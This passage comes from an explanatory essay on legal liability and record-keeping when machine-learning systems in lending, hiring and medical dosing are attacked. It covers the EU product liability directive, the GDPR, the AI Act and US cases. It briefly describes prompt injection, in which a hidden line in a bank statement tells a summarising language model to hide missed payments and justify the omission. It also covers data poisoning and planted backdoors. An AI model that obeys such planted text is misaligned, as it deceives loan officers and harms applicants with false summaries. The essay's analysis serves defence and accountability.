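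Multiplying the two methods' weights also causes problems. If an attack makes either method give race zero weight, the product is zero and race disappears from the combined explanation, however much weight the other method gives it. Negative values cause errors too. Chauhan and colleagues describe SHAP values as lying between 0 and 1, but a fact that lowers the score gets a negative value. If the courier's steady income counts in her favour under both methods, the product of the two negatives is positive, and her income will look like a reason to refuse her. A lender could ignore the signs, but then the explanation would no longer show which facts helped her and which hurt her.

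### Asking a language model for its reasons

When the bank uses a language model to summarise documents, it may also have the model explain the summaries. The model would then generate both the summary and the explanation from the same input. A hidden instruction in an applicant's bank statement could tell the model to leave out missed payments and to give a plausible reason why the payment history looks good. The loan officer might take the agreement between the summary and the explanation as confirmation.

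Testing which passages affected the model's output is safer than asking the model, because a planted passage can include an instruction not to cite it. The TracLLM tool does this without relying on the model's own account. It works on much the same principle as SHAP, but with passages of text in place of facts about an applicant. The officer can do a crude version by hand, by deleting a suspicious line and asking for the summary again.

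### A true explanation of a poisoned model

In the example of the broker's employee who invented 90 couriers, the bank trains its model on them in good faith. SHAP correctly shows that being a courier added 3.5 points to the real applicant's score. The bank tells her this, and that she would have got the loan with a more typical occupation. Both statements are true of the model, and the bank has described the procedure it actually applied, so her right to an explanation gives her nothing more.

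Her other rights don't help against poisoned training data either. Article 15 lets her see the data the bank holds about her, which would expose the comparison website's change to her address history, but with poisoning, the errors are in other people's rows. A real person could demand a correction to a false record, but the 90 couriers don't exist, so nobody will demand corrections to theirs.

The Vienna court asked the CJEU whether an explanation must include "information on the origin of the parameters or input variables". The CJEU's answer doesn't list this as a requirement. If the courier could find out that some of the training data came from a broker, that wouldn't prove anything was wrong with the data, but it would give her a question to put to the regulator, which the present letter does not. The expert's list of other people's scores wouldn't have helped her, because the same rule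 produced all of them.

A human reviewer who looks at the courier's score, the explanation and the bank's default rates for couriers will find that they all support the refusal, because the invented rows have affected all three. If the reviewer sets the score aside and reads her invoices and bank statements, the loan may look sound. The bank can then reverse the refusal without anyone discovering the 90 rows. This may be all the courier needs, and it is much faster than an investigation.

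Review does not help couriers who accept their refusal letters. But if someone tracks the results and reviewers keep overturning refusals in one trade, the bank has a sign that its model is wrong about that trade.

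## Who is liable when an attacked system causes harm?

If a reviewer reverses the refusal after three months, the courier gets her van but has still lost three months of work. If the refusal resulted from an attack, it is harder to say who should compensate her, because the attacker may be unknown, abroad or unable to pay.

In 2018, *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* asked who is liable when a product fails because of an adversarial example. In its example, a camera drone causes damage after its image recognition fails. The drone's maker took the recognition model from university researchers who had published it online, converted it to run on different software, and rented a cloud service to run it. The paper concluded that nobody would know who was liable for an injury until such a case came to trial.

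The paper's first reason was that courts had no industry standard for protecting a model against adversarial examples, which makes it hard for an injured person suing for negligence to show that the defendant took too little care. The paper cited an argument that any model with some errors on its test data will have adversarial examples, so even a maker that used the best model available would be selling a drone that somebody could fool. The second reason was that when several parties in a supply chain contribute components, it is hard to establish whose component failed.

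### Strict liability for software

Strict liability is a duty to compensate for harm without proof of carelessness. The EU has applied it to defective products since 1985, and the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) now expressly extends it to software. The claimant must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage.

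The new directive covers products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law by the same day. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, which left companies and courts unsure what counted as a product.

In its recitals, the explanatory notes that help courts interpret the articles, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024, final text before publication) treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer, whether customers install the software or use it through the cloud. If an update or the system's own continued learning changes it substantially, the changed system counts as newly supplied from that moment. A model first sold in 2025 could therefore come under the new rules after such a change.

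In the drone case, the injured person could claim from the drone's maker for a defect in any part the maker built in, so she would not have to work out whose part failed. If she could show that a particular component was defective, she could also claim from the company that made it. Each company would be liable to her for the full amount, and they would divide the cost afterwards. The university researchers would probably owe nothing, because the directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The company that built their model into its drone would be liable for the model's defects instead.

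An organisation that develops a system for its own use is also a manufacturer. A hospital that trains its own dosing model could therefore be strictly liable for it. Public funding doesn't exempt a product from the rules, according to the recitals. A deployer can also become a manufacturer by putting its own name on a system it bought or by modifying it substantially. Micallef Grimaud (2026), in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, warns that deployers can take on this liability inadvertently.

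### Is a vulnerable product defective?

Under Article 13(1), the most important rule for attacked systems, a manufacturer's liability isn't reduced because a third party also contributed to the damage. The recitals give the example of somebody who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability. But the rule only helps a claimant if the product was defective. If an attacker gets past protections that were as good as anyone could expect, the manufacturer owes nothing under the directive.

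A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use, any ability to keep learning after sale, and relevant cybersecurity requirements. Under the recitals, a product "can" be defective because of a vulnerability, for instance if it fails to meet safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements. That leaves open whether vulnerability to a known attack is enough.

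A manufacturer would argue that not every vulnerability can be a defect. If every model has adversarial examples, counting every vulnerability as a defect would make every product containing a model defective, and the test would no longer separate safe products from unsafe ones. The directive also says that a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists, so a competitor's more robust model would not by itself prove a defect.

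The claimant would answer that the public expects the same safety from a product even when its engineers have a hard problem to solve. The recitals support her in part, since they say that a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. So the maker of a dosing program couldn't escape liability by warning hospitals that attackers might manipulate the model.

Courts will probably do better to judge the whole product than the model inside it. Engineers may not be able to build an image model that nobody can fool, but they can give a drone a distance sensor that stops it before it hits someone, or prevent a dosing program from recommending more than a fixed maximum. A product without such a simple limit is arguably less safe than people are entitled to expect, whichever attack exposes the problem.

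Cases where no simple safeguard exists are harder. A court would have to decide how much protection the public could expect, and would probably ask what protection was normal at the time. A similar question about industry standards left the drone case unanswered in 2018. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* urged researchers to publish comparable tests of attacks and defences, partly to give lawyers a basis for a standard. Written requirements also help, because the court presumes that a product was defective if the claimant shows that it broke a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent her kind of injury. The AI Act's security duties for high-risk systems may supply such rules once they apply.

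### A patient and a poisoned dosing program

The 2018 paper also mentions an experiment in which researchers poisoned a healthcare dataset so that a model changed the doses of a tenth of the patients by 359%. A dose can't fall by more than 100%, so this must mean an increase to about 4.6 times the original amount, for example from 5 milligrams to 23.

Suppose a company starts selling a dosing program to hospitals in 2027. An outsider has added false records to the program's training data, and a patient suffers internal bleeding after taking 23 milligrams of a blood thinner. The directive covers bodily injury and resulting losses, such as medical costs and lost income. It also covers pain and suffering where national law compensates for them.

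She still has to prove that the program was defective and that the defect caused the bleeding. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. According to the recitals, the company may have to compile new documents. If the company refuses to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the program was defective.

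The court also presumes a defect after an obvious malfunction. The patient could argue that a dose 4.6 times too high is an obvious malfunction. The company might answer that the error was not obvious, because 23 milligrams is a normal dose for some people.

A further presumption applies if the case is so complex that, even after disclosure, she would face excessive difficulties in proving a defect or its link to her injury. She then only has to show that the defect or the link is likely. The recitals list machine learning as an example of such complexity, and she doesn't have to explain how the model works. The company may try to rebut any of these presumptions.

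She can therefore win without anyone finding out who poisoned the data, or even that someone did, because her case is about a program that recommended a dangerous dose. The company has to find out who was responsible only afterwards, if it wants to recover the money from a data supplier or the attacker. This takes a great burden off the injured person, because tracing poisoned data to a person is often impossible.

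The company's right to recover money from the data supplier is less certain. Training data might count as a component, which can be any intangible item that a manufacturer integrates into a product. But under the recitals, information is not a product, and training data are arguably just information. The directive doesn't mention training data, so the company would be safer with a contract that makes the supplier liable for false records.

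The rules on evidence also have gaps. The company must disclose only evidence that it has. If it routinely deletes its training data, it can truthfully say that it has nothing to hand over, and it is unclear whether a court could treat that as a refusal to disclose. The recitals extend the presumption of defect to products that lack a legally required means of logging, but don't mention logs that somebody later erased. The directive doesn't regulate evidence held by third parties, such as the hospital's record of what the doctor saw on the screen. National procedural rules determine whether the patient can get such evidence.

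Even if a doctor approved the 23 milligrams without question, the company's liability would stay the same, because the rule on third parties covers omissions as well as acts. Only the patient's own fault, or that of someone she is responsible for, can reduce what the company owes her. She might also sue the hospital for medical negligence under national law.

An injured patient has three years to sue, counted from when she knew or should have known about the damage, the defect and the company that can be held liable. Her right to sue normally expires ten years after the product went on the market, or after 25 years if the injury was slow to emerge. A patient who bled in the second year would be too late if the poisoning came to light in the twelfth year.

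### Defects that nobody could discover

A manufacturer is normally excused if it can show that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. The directive removes this defence if the defect is due to software, its updates or a lack of updates needed for safety, as long as these are within the manufacturer's control. The company therefore could not use this defence if an attacker poisoned the dosing program through data the program learned from after it was sold. The company would have a better case if it had supplied a security update that the hospital did not install.

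A manufacturer also has a defence if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The recitals refer to the most advanced knowledge accessible, so the company can't rely on its own ignorance. The defence looks weak for 90 invented borrowers or a few hundred invented patients, because someone could have checked whether they existed.

Liability is harder to decide when the attack is a hidden backdoor. If the dosing company bought its model from a vendor whose engineer had planted one of the undetectable backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues described, the company could argue that research shows the defect was undiscoverable.

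However, the engineer's training code or messages might have revealed the backdoor, and the directive doesn't limit how someone might discover a defect. Also, the company can use this defence only after someone has found the backdoor, and it then has to explain why nobody could have found it the same way earlier.

A claimant could also argue that the real defect was letting one model set doses with no fixed maximum, since experts have known since 2022 that outsourced training carries this risk. Anyone could have discovered that defect. A court that considered only the particular backdoor might still accept the defence, and the patient would then have to rely on national law against the hospital, the vendor or the engineer.

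The defence could also weaken over time. Under the recitals, knowledge counts if it is available while the manufacturer controls the product, and that control lasts as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. If researchers published a way to detect such backdoors in 2029, a company that could still update its program would struggle to rely on what was known in 2027.

Liability may also depend on the country. Member states may keep existing laws that make manufacturers liable even for undiscoverable defects, if they notify the European Commission by 9 December 2026. They may introduce new ones for specific categories of product where the public interest justifies it.

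### The courier's claim

The courier can't get compensation under the directive. It covers death and injury, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. The recitals exclude pure economic loss and discrimination when they occur on their own, and her three months without work are a purely economic loss. It makes no difference that the bank is the manufacturer of its own scoring model or that the model was poisoned.

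Her best-known alternative is Article 82 of the GDPR, which lets anyone claim compensation for damage they suffer because of an infringement of the GDPR, including purely financial loss. The bank is a controller because it decides why and how to process her data. A controller escapes liability only if it proves that it is "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage.

The EU's Court of Justice explained what this means in *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (C-340/21, 2023). In 2019 attackers had broken into the systems of Bulgaria's revenue agency and published the personal data of more than six million people. One woman sought about €510 in compensation because she feared that somebody would misuse her data. The agency said that it had taken all necessary measures and couldn't be liable for a malicious attack by outsiders, and the first Bulgarian court dismissed her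 claim.

The Court of Justice ruled that a successful attack doesn't prove that security was inadequate, because the GDPR requires organisations to reduce risks, not to eliminate them all. But the controller has to prove that its security was appropriate, and the national court must examine the measures themselves and their practical effects. A controller that made a breach possible by neglecting its duties may have to pay compensation even if an outsider carried out the attack, unless it proves that its neglect didn't cause the damage. Fear of misuse can in itself count as damage, according to the court's press release *Cybercrime* (2023).

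The ruling helps the courier most if a hacker breaks into the bank and changes her time at her address from 25 months to 23. Under the GDPR, a data breach includes the unlawful alteration of data. The Bulgarian case was about disclosure, but the court relied on general duties that apply to both. The bank would have to prove that its security was appropriate. If the owner of the comparison website made the change before the form reached the bank, nobody breached the bank's security. He falsified her data himself, so she would have a much stronger claim against him.

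The ruling is hard to apply to the 90 invented couriers, because the GDPR protects information about real people. She would have to argue something broader, for example that the bank processed her data unfairly by scoring her with a model whose training data it had not checked. The GDPR requires fair processing, but the Bulgarian case doesn't settle whether a court would accept that argument.

Even then, the bank could avoid paying by showing that a sound model would also have refused her. If it still has the training data, it can delete the 90 rows, retrain the model and score her file again. A new score of 7%, below the bank's 8% limit, would support her claim, while a score of 9% would suggest that she lost nothing through the poisoning. If the bank has deleted the data, neither side can run this test.

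She may have a simpler claim that doesn't involve the attack. If the bank unlawfully denied her a human review or gave her a false explanation, it infringed the GDPR. She would have to show that the infringement cost her money, for instance because a prompt review would have got her the loan three months earlier.

### Discrimination and national fault rules

Discrimination law protects people on grounds such as race, sex, age or disability, and being a courier is not one of them. The courier might still have a claim if most of the couriers who applied belonged to one ethnic group, so that a rule against couriers mainly hurt that group. Such claims concern the effect of a practice, and in the American version, called disparate impact, the claimant doesn't have to prove intent to discriminate. A bank could therefore lose such a case over a model that a stranger had poisoned.

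Otherwise she depends on national fault rules, under which she would have to show that the bank was careless in buying the broker's data or failing to check them, and that this caused her loss. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have made such claims easier by letting courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume causation. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025, and Micallef Grimaud describes what remains as complex, case-by-case analysis under national law.

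The withdrawal hurt the courier more than the patient, because the patient can still rely on the product directive for disclosure and presumptions. The courier's loss is financial, so she has to prove fault using whatever procedures her country's courts provide.

### Proposals in Britain

The new directive applies in Northern Ireland but not in Great Britain, where the Consumer Protection Act 1987 still implements the old European rules. On 8 October 2026 the Law Commission, which recommends reforms for England and Wales, opened a consultation that runs until 14 January 2027. According to its *Product liability* page, the Commission provisionally proposes to treat software and AI systems as products and expects to publish its final report in late 2027. The government would then decide whether to legislate.

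Its most original proposal covers cases with exceptional evidential difficulties. Mondaq's *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?* explains that the defendant could either accept the alleged defect, with damages starting at 50% and open to adjustment, or take on the burden of proving that there was no defect.

If the poisoned patient's losses came to £100,000, the dosing company could accept the defect and start from £50,000. A company that had kept its training data and logs might prefer to contest the claim, because it could show what had happened, while one that had lost them would be more likely to settle for half. That rewards companies for keeping good records, but a patient with a sound claim might get only half her losses because the company kept bad ones.

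The Law Commission proposes keeping the defence for undiscoverable defects and allowing compensation for destroyed or corrupted data, but not for data leaks. Its proposals concern injury, psychiatric harm, property and data, so they would probably help the courier no more than the EU's directive would.

Other British reforms might reach further. On 28 October the government promised to consult next year on "where liability for cyber breaches should sit" (Martin, 2026, *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*). It has not said whether it wants to let victims sue, impose legal duties on software companies, or do both. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights complained in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that AI developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who are often less powerful and less able to spot the risks.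 In the bank's case, the vendor's contract might leave the bank to pay for an error that only the vendor could have noticed.

### Suing the vendor in the United States

American courts are considering whether a vendor can be directly liable for decisions that its customers make with its software. In the most closely watched case, *Mobley v. Workday*, rejected applicants say that the AI tools in Workday's recruitment platform, which many employers use, screen people out because of their race, age, sex or disability. Workday calls the claims false and says its customers keep full control of hiring, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*. The judge dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept those based on disparate impact.

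Workday was not the applicants' prospective employer, so they argued that it was liable as the employers' agent. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, the court found this plausible because employers had allegedly handed Workday their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. This argument becomes stronger the more a customer lets the software decide.

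In June 2026 the court allowed claims under California's employment law to proceed as well, including those of applicants who lived and sought work outside California. *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris, reports that the court rejected Workday's argument that it could be liable only if the employer was. An agent can be directly liable for its own discriminatory conduct. None of these rulings decides whether the tools discriminated.

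The next dispute is whether the applicants can sue together. The court gave preliminary permission for a nationwide age-discrimination claim in 2025. In September 2026 the applicants asked for class status covering age, sex, disability and race (Hoff, 2026, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*). On 10 November Workday asked the court not to let them proceed as a group, arguing that they can't show it used the tools on all of them in the same way (Hoff, 2026, *Workday Seeks To Unwind Collective In AI Hiring Bias Suit*).

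Nobody in the Workday case alleges an attack, but the disparate-impact theory would matter if someone poisoned a hiring tool. The claim is about whom the tool rejected, so applicants wouldn't need to know that an attacker had changed it. The dispute over whether applicants can sue as a group could matter just as much. An attack on one shared model might affect applicants to thousands of employers in the same way, while an attack on a single employer's settings would strengthen Workday's argument about differences.

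A rejected applicant may also lose without a court ever deciding whether AI was involved. *Hiring Bias Rulings Show Employer Risks Beyond AI* (Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy, 2026) describes two recent decisions that show how. An attack on the software would be even less likely to come up in such a case.

As of 2018, American courts had generally not held software vendors liable under product-liability law for injuries caused by conventional attacks on their software. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* suggested that the new kinds of harm caused by machine-learning products might change this. A patient who sued for negligence instead would have to show what a careful developer would have done.

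### Is tricking a model hacking?

The attacker should be the obvious person to hold liable. The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1984, broadly prohibits accessing or damaging a computer without authorisation, and exceeding authorised access. Offenders can be prosecuted, and their victims can sue them.

According to *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning*, someone who intercepts and alters a model while a company is downloading it clearly breaks this law. Most attacks on machine learning are less like a break-in, because the attacker sends the system an input that it was built to accept. The paper suggests that prosecutors could still argue that the poisoned records in the dosing experiment were a form of "code" that damaged the model. It also suggests that they could argue similarly about a cheque that someone alters so that a bank's software reads a higher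 amount, with the bank's lost money as the damage.

Other lawyers had doubts. Ryan Calo and colleagues, whose 2018 paper asked whether tricking a robot is hacking, questioned whether the Act's definitions were adequate. Two people who had worked on *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* later took a narrower view of evasion. At a security conference covered in SC Media's *Hacking laws are a round hole for machine learning's square peg*, they and their co-presenters said that, of the main kinds of attack, only poisoning would cause damage as the Act defines it. One of them, Kendra Albert, compared attacking models to a card game, saying it was "much more like playing Go Fish, than it is like hacking a computer".

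Prosecutors could also rely on a company's terms of service, because some courts had held that breaking them could amount to exceeding authorised access. The US Supreme Court narrowed this part of the Act in 2021, in *Van Buren v. United States*. It held that a police sergeant who searched a licence-plate database in return for money had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was allowed to use that database. By the same reasoning, an applicant who is allowed to upload a bank statement doesn't exceed his access by adding a line in white type. The court left open whether a contract can put part of a computer off limits without a technical barrier.

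Fraud and contract law often fit better. If the comparison website operated in the United States, prosecutors could consider wire fraud charges against its owner, whether or not his lie counted as hacking, because he lied to a lender over the internet to earn a commission. The bank could sue him if its agreement with the website forbade submitting false data. The courier isn't a party to that agreement, so it probably wouldn't help her.

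A stranger who plants false records where the broker will collect them has no contract with anyone. The Act applies most plausibly to poisoning, but the 2018 paper notes that with systems that learn from the public, such as Microsoft's chatbot Tay, it is hard to say when an ordinary input becomes malicious or at what point the system is damaged. A prosecutor would also have to prove that a particular person planted the records on purpose, which the records alone can't show.

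## What must organisations do and record before anything goes wrong?

Records can help an investigator only if somebody decided to keep them before anyone suspected an attack. In the European Union, the AI Act will regulate much of this record-keeping for high-risk systems, which include credit scoring. The Act places some duties on providers and others on deployers. The bank has both kinds because it built the scoring model it uses. An employer that buys a screening tool normally has only a deployer's duties.

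### From prevention to reporting

| Duty | Who bears it | What it helps establish |
|---|---|---|
| Article 15(5): security against attacks | Provider | Whether anyone took enough care |
| Article 12: automatic logs | Provider | What the system did |
| Articles 19 and 26: keeping the logs | Provider and deployer, each for the logs it controls | Whether the evidence still exists |
| Article 14: human oversight | Provider designs for it, deployer appoints the people | Who could have stopped the decision |
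| Article 73: reporting serious incidents | Provider, or the deployer if it can't reach the provider | Whether an outside authority finds out |

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires a high-risk system to be resilient against unauthorised third parties who try to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider needs measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks such as data poisoning and adversarial examples. In the case of the 90 invented couriers, the bank might prevent the attack by checking that the broker's borrowers exist, or detect it by noticing that couriers' default rate jumped after one delivery of data. It could respond by suspending the model, and resolve the problem by retraining it without the false rows.

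Because prevention sometimes fails, the system must also be able to record events automatically throughout its life. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, the logs serve to identify risky situations and substantial changes to the system, and to monitor it in use. The provider and the deployer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Banks keep theirs with the records that financial regulation already requires. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a bank that follows financial regulation's governance rules also fulfils its duty to monitor the system.

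Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, interpret its output and overrule it. The deployer has to appoint people with the competence and authority to do so. According to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, an organisational chart doesn't prove that oversight exists. Better evidence would be a named reviewer, a rule for when that person intervenes, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. A log showing that loan officers almost never overrule a score would count against the bank.

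Providers must report a serious incident immediately, and no later than 15 days after they become aware of it, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*. For a widespread infringement, they have two days. Until the provider has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

The courier's refusal probably wouldn't count as a serious incident. The definition in Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, a copy of the legal text, covers serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Three months of lost work aren't on that list, so the bank would have to report only if the refusals broke, say, discrimination or data protection law. If nobody notices an attack, the reporting deadline never starts to run.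 The Commission's guidance was due by 2 August 2025. It published a draft with a reporting template that September, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*.

Article 15(5) concerns unauthorised third parties, which wouldn't describe a bank that sets its own model to refuse couriers.

### When the duties begin

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed Articles 12, 14, 15, 19 and 26. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in regulated products, such as medical devices. Article 73 kept its original date of 2 August 2026 but, like the right to an explanation in Article 86, may have no effect until the classification rules start.

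The exemption for older systems covers a whole type and model. If a vendor sells one copy of a screening tool before December 2027, it can keep selling that tool afterwards without meeting these requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. The regulation doesn't specify whether retraining on new data counts as a significant change, which matters to a bank that retrains its model every month. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

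In the meantime, the act's bans on certain practices, its rules for general-purpose models and some transparency duties already apply, according to the law firm Cooley. None of these requires the bank to log its scores. The GDPR requires appropriate security for personal data, and the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks since January 2025, requires them to record computer incidents and report major ones. Both laws suit a break-in at the bank better than the purchase of a file that contains records of 90 people who don't exist.

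### How secure is secure enough?

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) compares Article 15 with the research that providers would use to comply with it, and finds that lawyers and researchers use the same words differently. Machine-learning researchers call a model robust if its outputs hold up when conditions change, and "adversarial robustness" covers changes made by an attacker. In the act, robustness concerns only accidents such as errors and faults, while attacks come under cybersecurity. An engineer told to make a system robust might therefore spend months on adversarial examples without meeting the robustness requirement.

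The difference also affects how much protection the law requires. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" against accidents but only "resilient" against attacks. Nolte and colleagues read the second standard as slightly lower, because a provider has less control over outsiders than over its own mistakes. A provider that can't tell whether an incident was sabotage or a failed import therefore has some reason to call the incident an attack.

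Complete protection isn't required, since no known defence stops every attack. The provider has to balance the system's purpose, the state of the art and the remaining risk, none of which sets a numerical target. Security is also hard to measure. Researchers usually measure how much accuracy a model loses when somebody manipulates its inputs, so the same model can look strong or weak depending on the accuracy measure. Suppose ten of 1,000 loan applications are fraudulent and an attack gets all ten approved. The share of correct decisions falls by at most one percentage point, even though the bank catches none of the fraud.

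The act also separates ordinary vulnerabilities from "AI-specific" ones without defining either. Nolte and colleagues suggest treating a vulnerability as AI-specific if it would disappear when hand-written rules replaced the model. The vulnerability in the invented couriers' case passes this test, because a fixed limit on debt wouldn't change however many false borrowers the broker supplied. Hidden keywords in a résumé are harder to classify, since a simple keyword filter would count them too. The term "model flaws", which Article 15(5) lists beside the attacks, has no established meaning in the research.

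Most research tests models by themselves, while the act regulates whole systems. Nolte and colleagues conclude that providers must assess each component and then combine the results. At the bank, that would include the vendor's component that reads payslips, which tests of the scoring model would not cover.

The act requires organisational as well as technical measures against accidents, but it mentions only technical solutions against attacks. This leaves out measures such as separating duties so that one employee can't both buy data and approve it for training. Deployers must take organisational measures to use a system according to its instructions, which narrows the gap. Nolte and colleagues had no evidence of how companies cope in practice because the rules were too new.

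### Standards that aren't ready

Harmonised standards, which are technical specifications, should answer many of these questions. Once the Commission accepts them, a provider that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to deliver the standards by 30 April 2025, including ones for robustness and cybersecurity. The standards were late, and the European Union gave the delay as a main reason for postponing the high-risk duties. The draft standard prEN ISO/IEC 24970 is supposed to provide concrete guidance on logging, according to appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a German guide for engineers.

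Under the amended act, a high-risk system can meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements through the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital elements. The system must fall under that law too, and the manufacturer's formal declaration must cover the Article 15 requirements. This may help a vendor that sells software, but probably not a bank that builds a model for its own use.

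In the United States, NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks gives engineers a common vocabulary and describes mitigations and their limits. It is voluntary and doesn't specify which records a company should keep.

### Would the logs be enough for a traceback?

Keeping only what the AI Act expressly requires would probably not be enough. The appliedAI guide notes that the act doesn't specify which data a log must contain, so providers have to work that out from the system's purpose and their own risk assessment. The act sets a minimum list only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database, any input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The act has no such list for lending, though one would have been very useful to the courier.

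| What the investigator wants to know | Record needed | What the AI Act requires for credit scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Did someone alter the courier's application? | The application exactly as the model received it | Logs suited to the system's purpose, with no express duty to store inputs |
| Which model scored her? | A saved copy of that version | Logs that help identify substantial changes, with no express duty to keep old versions |
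| Did poisoned data raise her score? | The complete training data | A description of the data |
| What did the language model read? | The full text of its input | No express duty to store it |
| Who supplied the bad rows? | The delivery each row came from, and who had access | General information about where the data came from |

The description comes from the technical documentation, which the provider must keep for ten years after the system goes on the market. The European Commission's *Recital 71* explains that this documentation should cover the algorithms, data, training and testing. An investigator who arrives in the seventh month could therefore find a full description of how the bank built its model but no record of what the model did with the courier's application.

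Six months is short compared with the time these disputes take. The woman who was refused a mobile phone contract in Austria was still in court more than five years after a first ruling in her favour, and an injured patient has three years to sue under the product liability directive. The bank will probably keep its logs for longer because of financial regulation, but an employer might not. California's civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for at least four years, including data used to develop or customise a system for a particular employer.

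The appliedAI guide recommends better records than the law spells out. Besides logging each input and output, a provider would give every version of its data a unique identifier, record which data went into each training run, and save enough to reconstruct how it produced each model. An investigator could then trace the courier's score to the model version that produced it, and then to the exact 200,090 rows used to train it.

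A lender can't reasonably cite storage as a reason for not keeping its training data. If each row takes up a kilobyte, the bank's training data fill about 200 megabytes, and a complete copy every month for ten years comes to 24 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. Storage is harder for language models, whose training collections are enormous. For the bank, the bigger obstacle is the GDPR, which doesn't allow organisations to keep personal data longer than they need them. The bank would have to justify the archive, restrict access to it and set a date for deleting it.

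Both retention duties cover only logs under the organisation's control, so a cloud company may hold useful records that neither article covers. The AI Act requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and whoever supplies its models, tools, services or components, specifying the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The European Union made breaches of this duty finable under the act in 2026. The duty clearly covers the vendor that reads the bank's payslips, but its coverage of the broker is less clear, because data isn't among the listed supplies. The bank would do better to require in its contract that the broker keep copies of its deliveries and show where each record came from.

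The EU's AI Office may order companies it supervises to retain data and documents, but it has no such power over a bank's own credit model, which financial supervisors oversee. A retention order can't recover anything the company has already deleted. Article 12 also doesn't expressly require logs that reveal later changes, so a complete log may still have been falsified.

### Writing security into the documentation

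Much of what an investigator needs could go into documents that developers already know. Model Cards are short standard descriptions of a model, and Datasheets for Datasets are questionnaires about a dataset's origin, contents and uses. Neither has a section on security. Appel (2025), in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, proposes adding one to Model Cards, covering five matters:

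- how attractive the model is to attackers and who has access to it
- where the training and test data came from, and whether anyone cleaned them
- which protections the developers applied to the model
- which limits they placed on queries, to prevent theft of the model or its data
- which security tests they ran, and with what results

For datasets, she adds questions about whether the purpose of the data raises the risk of attack, whether anyone took measures against attacks, which successful attacks are known, and whether there will be security updates.

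These questions would help an auditor more than an investigator. The broker could truthfully answer that it knows of no attack on its data, because it doesn't know about its employee. A datasheet also describes a whole collection, but the 90 invented couriers are in particular rows. Adding a column to the bank's table to record which delivery each row came in would help a traceback more than a page of general answers.

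Appel acknowledges that a public description of a model's defences may help attackers, and that the people who fill in the forms may not know the answers, which leads to false documentation. Low uptake is the greater worry. A study she cites found that fewer than half of the models it examined on a site that encourages Model Cards had one. Of those cards, fewer than a fifth had anything in the section on risks and limitations.

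Nobody has tested whether security documentation makes systems safer. Appel suggests having some teams in a company use the new forms and others not, then attacking both groups' systems in the same way and comparing the results. The experiment would be worth running, but the company should assign teams at random, because teams that volunteer for extra paperwork may well be more careful to begin with.

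### Process controls or a stronger model?

Keeping copies, checking suppliers and logging decisions all change the process around a model. The alternative is to make the model robust, which to researchers means able to withstand manipulated inputs. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) argued in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that most companies should begin with the process. At the time, robust training could take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary training, and the resulting models usually made more mistakes on unmanipulated inputs.

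They put the trade-off into a formula. Let *A* be the accuracy of the ordinary model, *p* the share of inputs that are attacks, and *z* the accuracy the robust model gives up. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the robust model gets attacked inputs wrong only as often as any others. If every mistake costs the same, and leaving aside the cost of training, the robust model is worth having only when

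z < A × p

If the standard model is 95% accurate and attacks occur in 1% of cases, *z* must be below 0.95 percentage points, so the robust model must be more than 94.05% accurate.

The answer changes a great deal if successful attacks cost more than ordinary mistakes. When an attack costs *k* times as much, the same reasoning gives

z < kAp ÷ (1 − p + kp)

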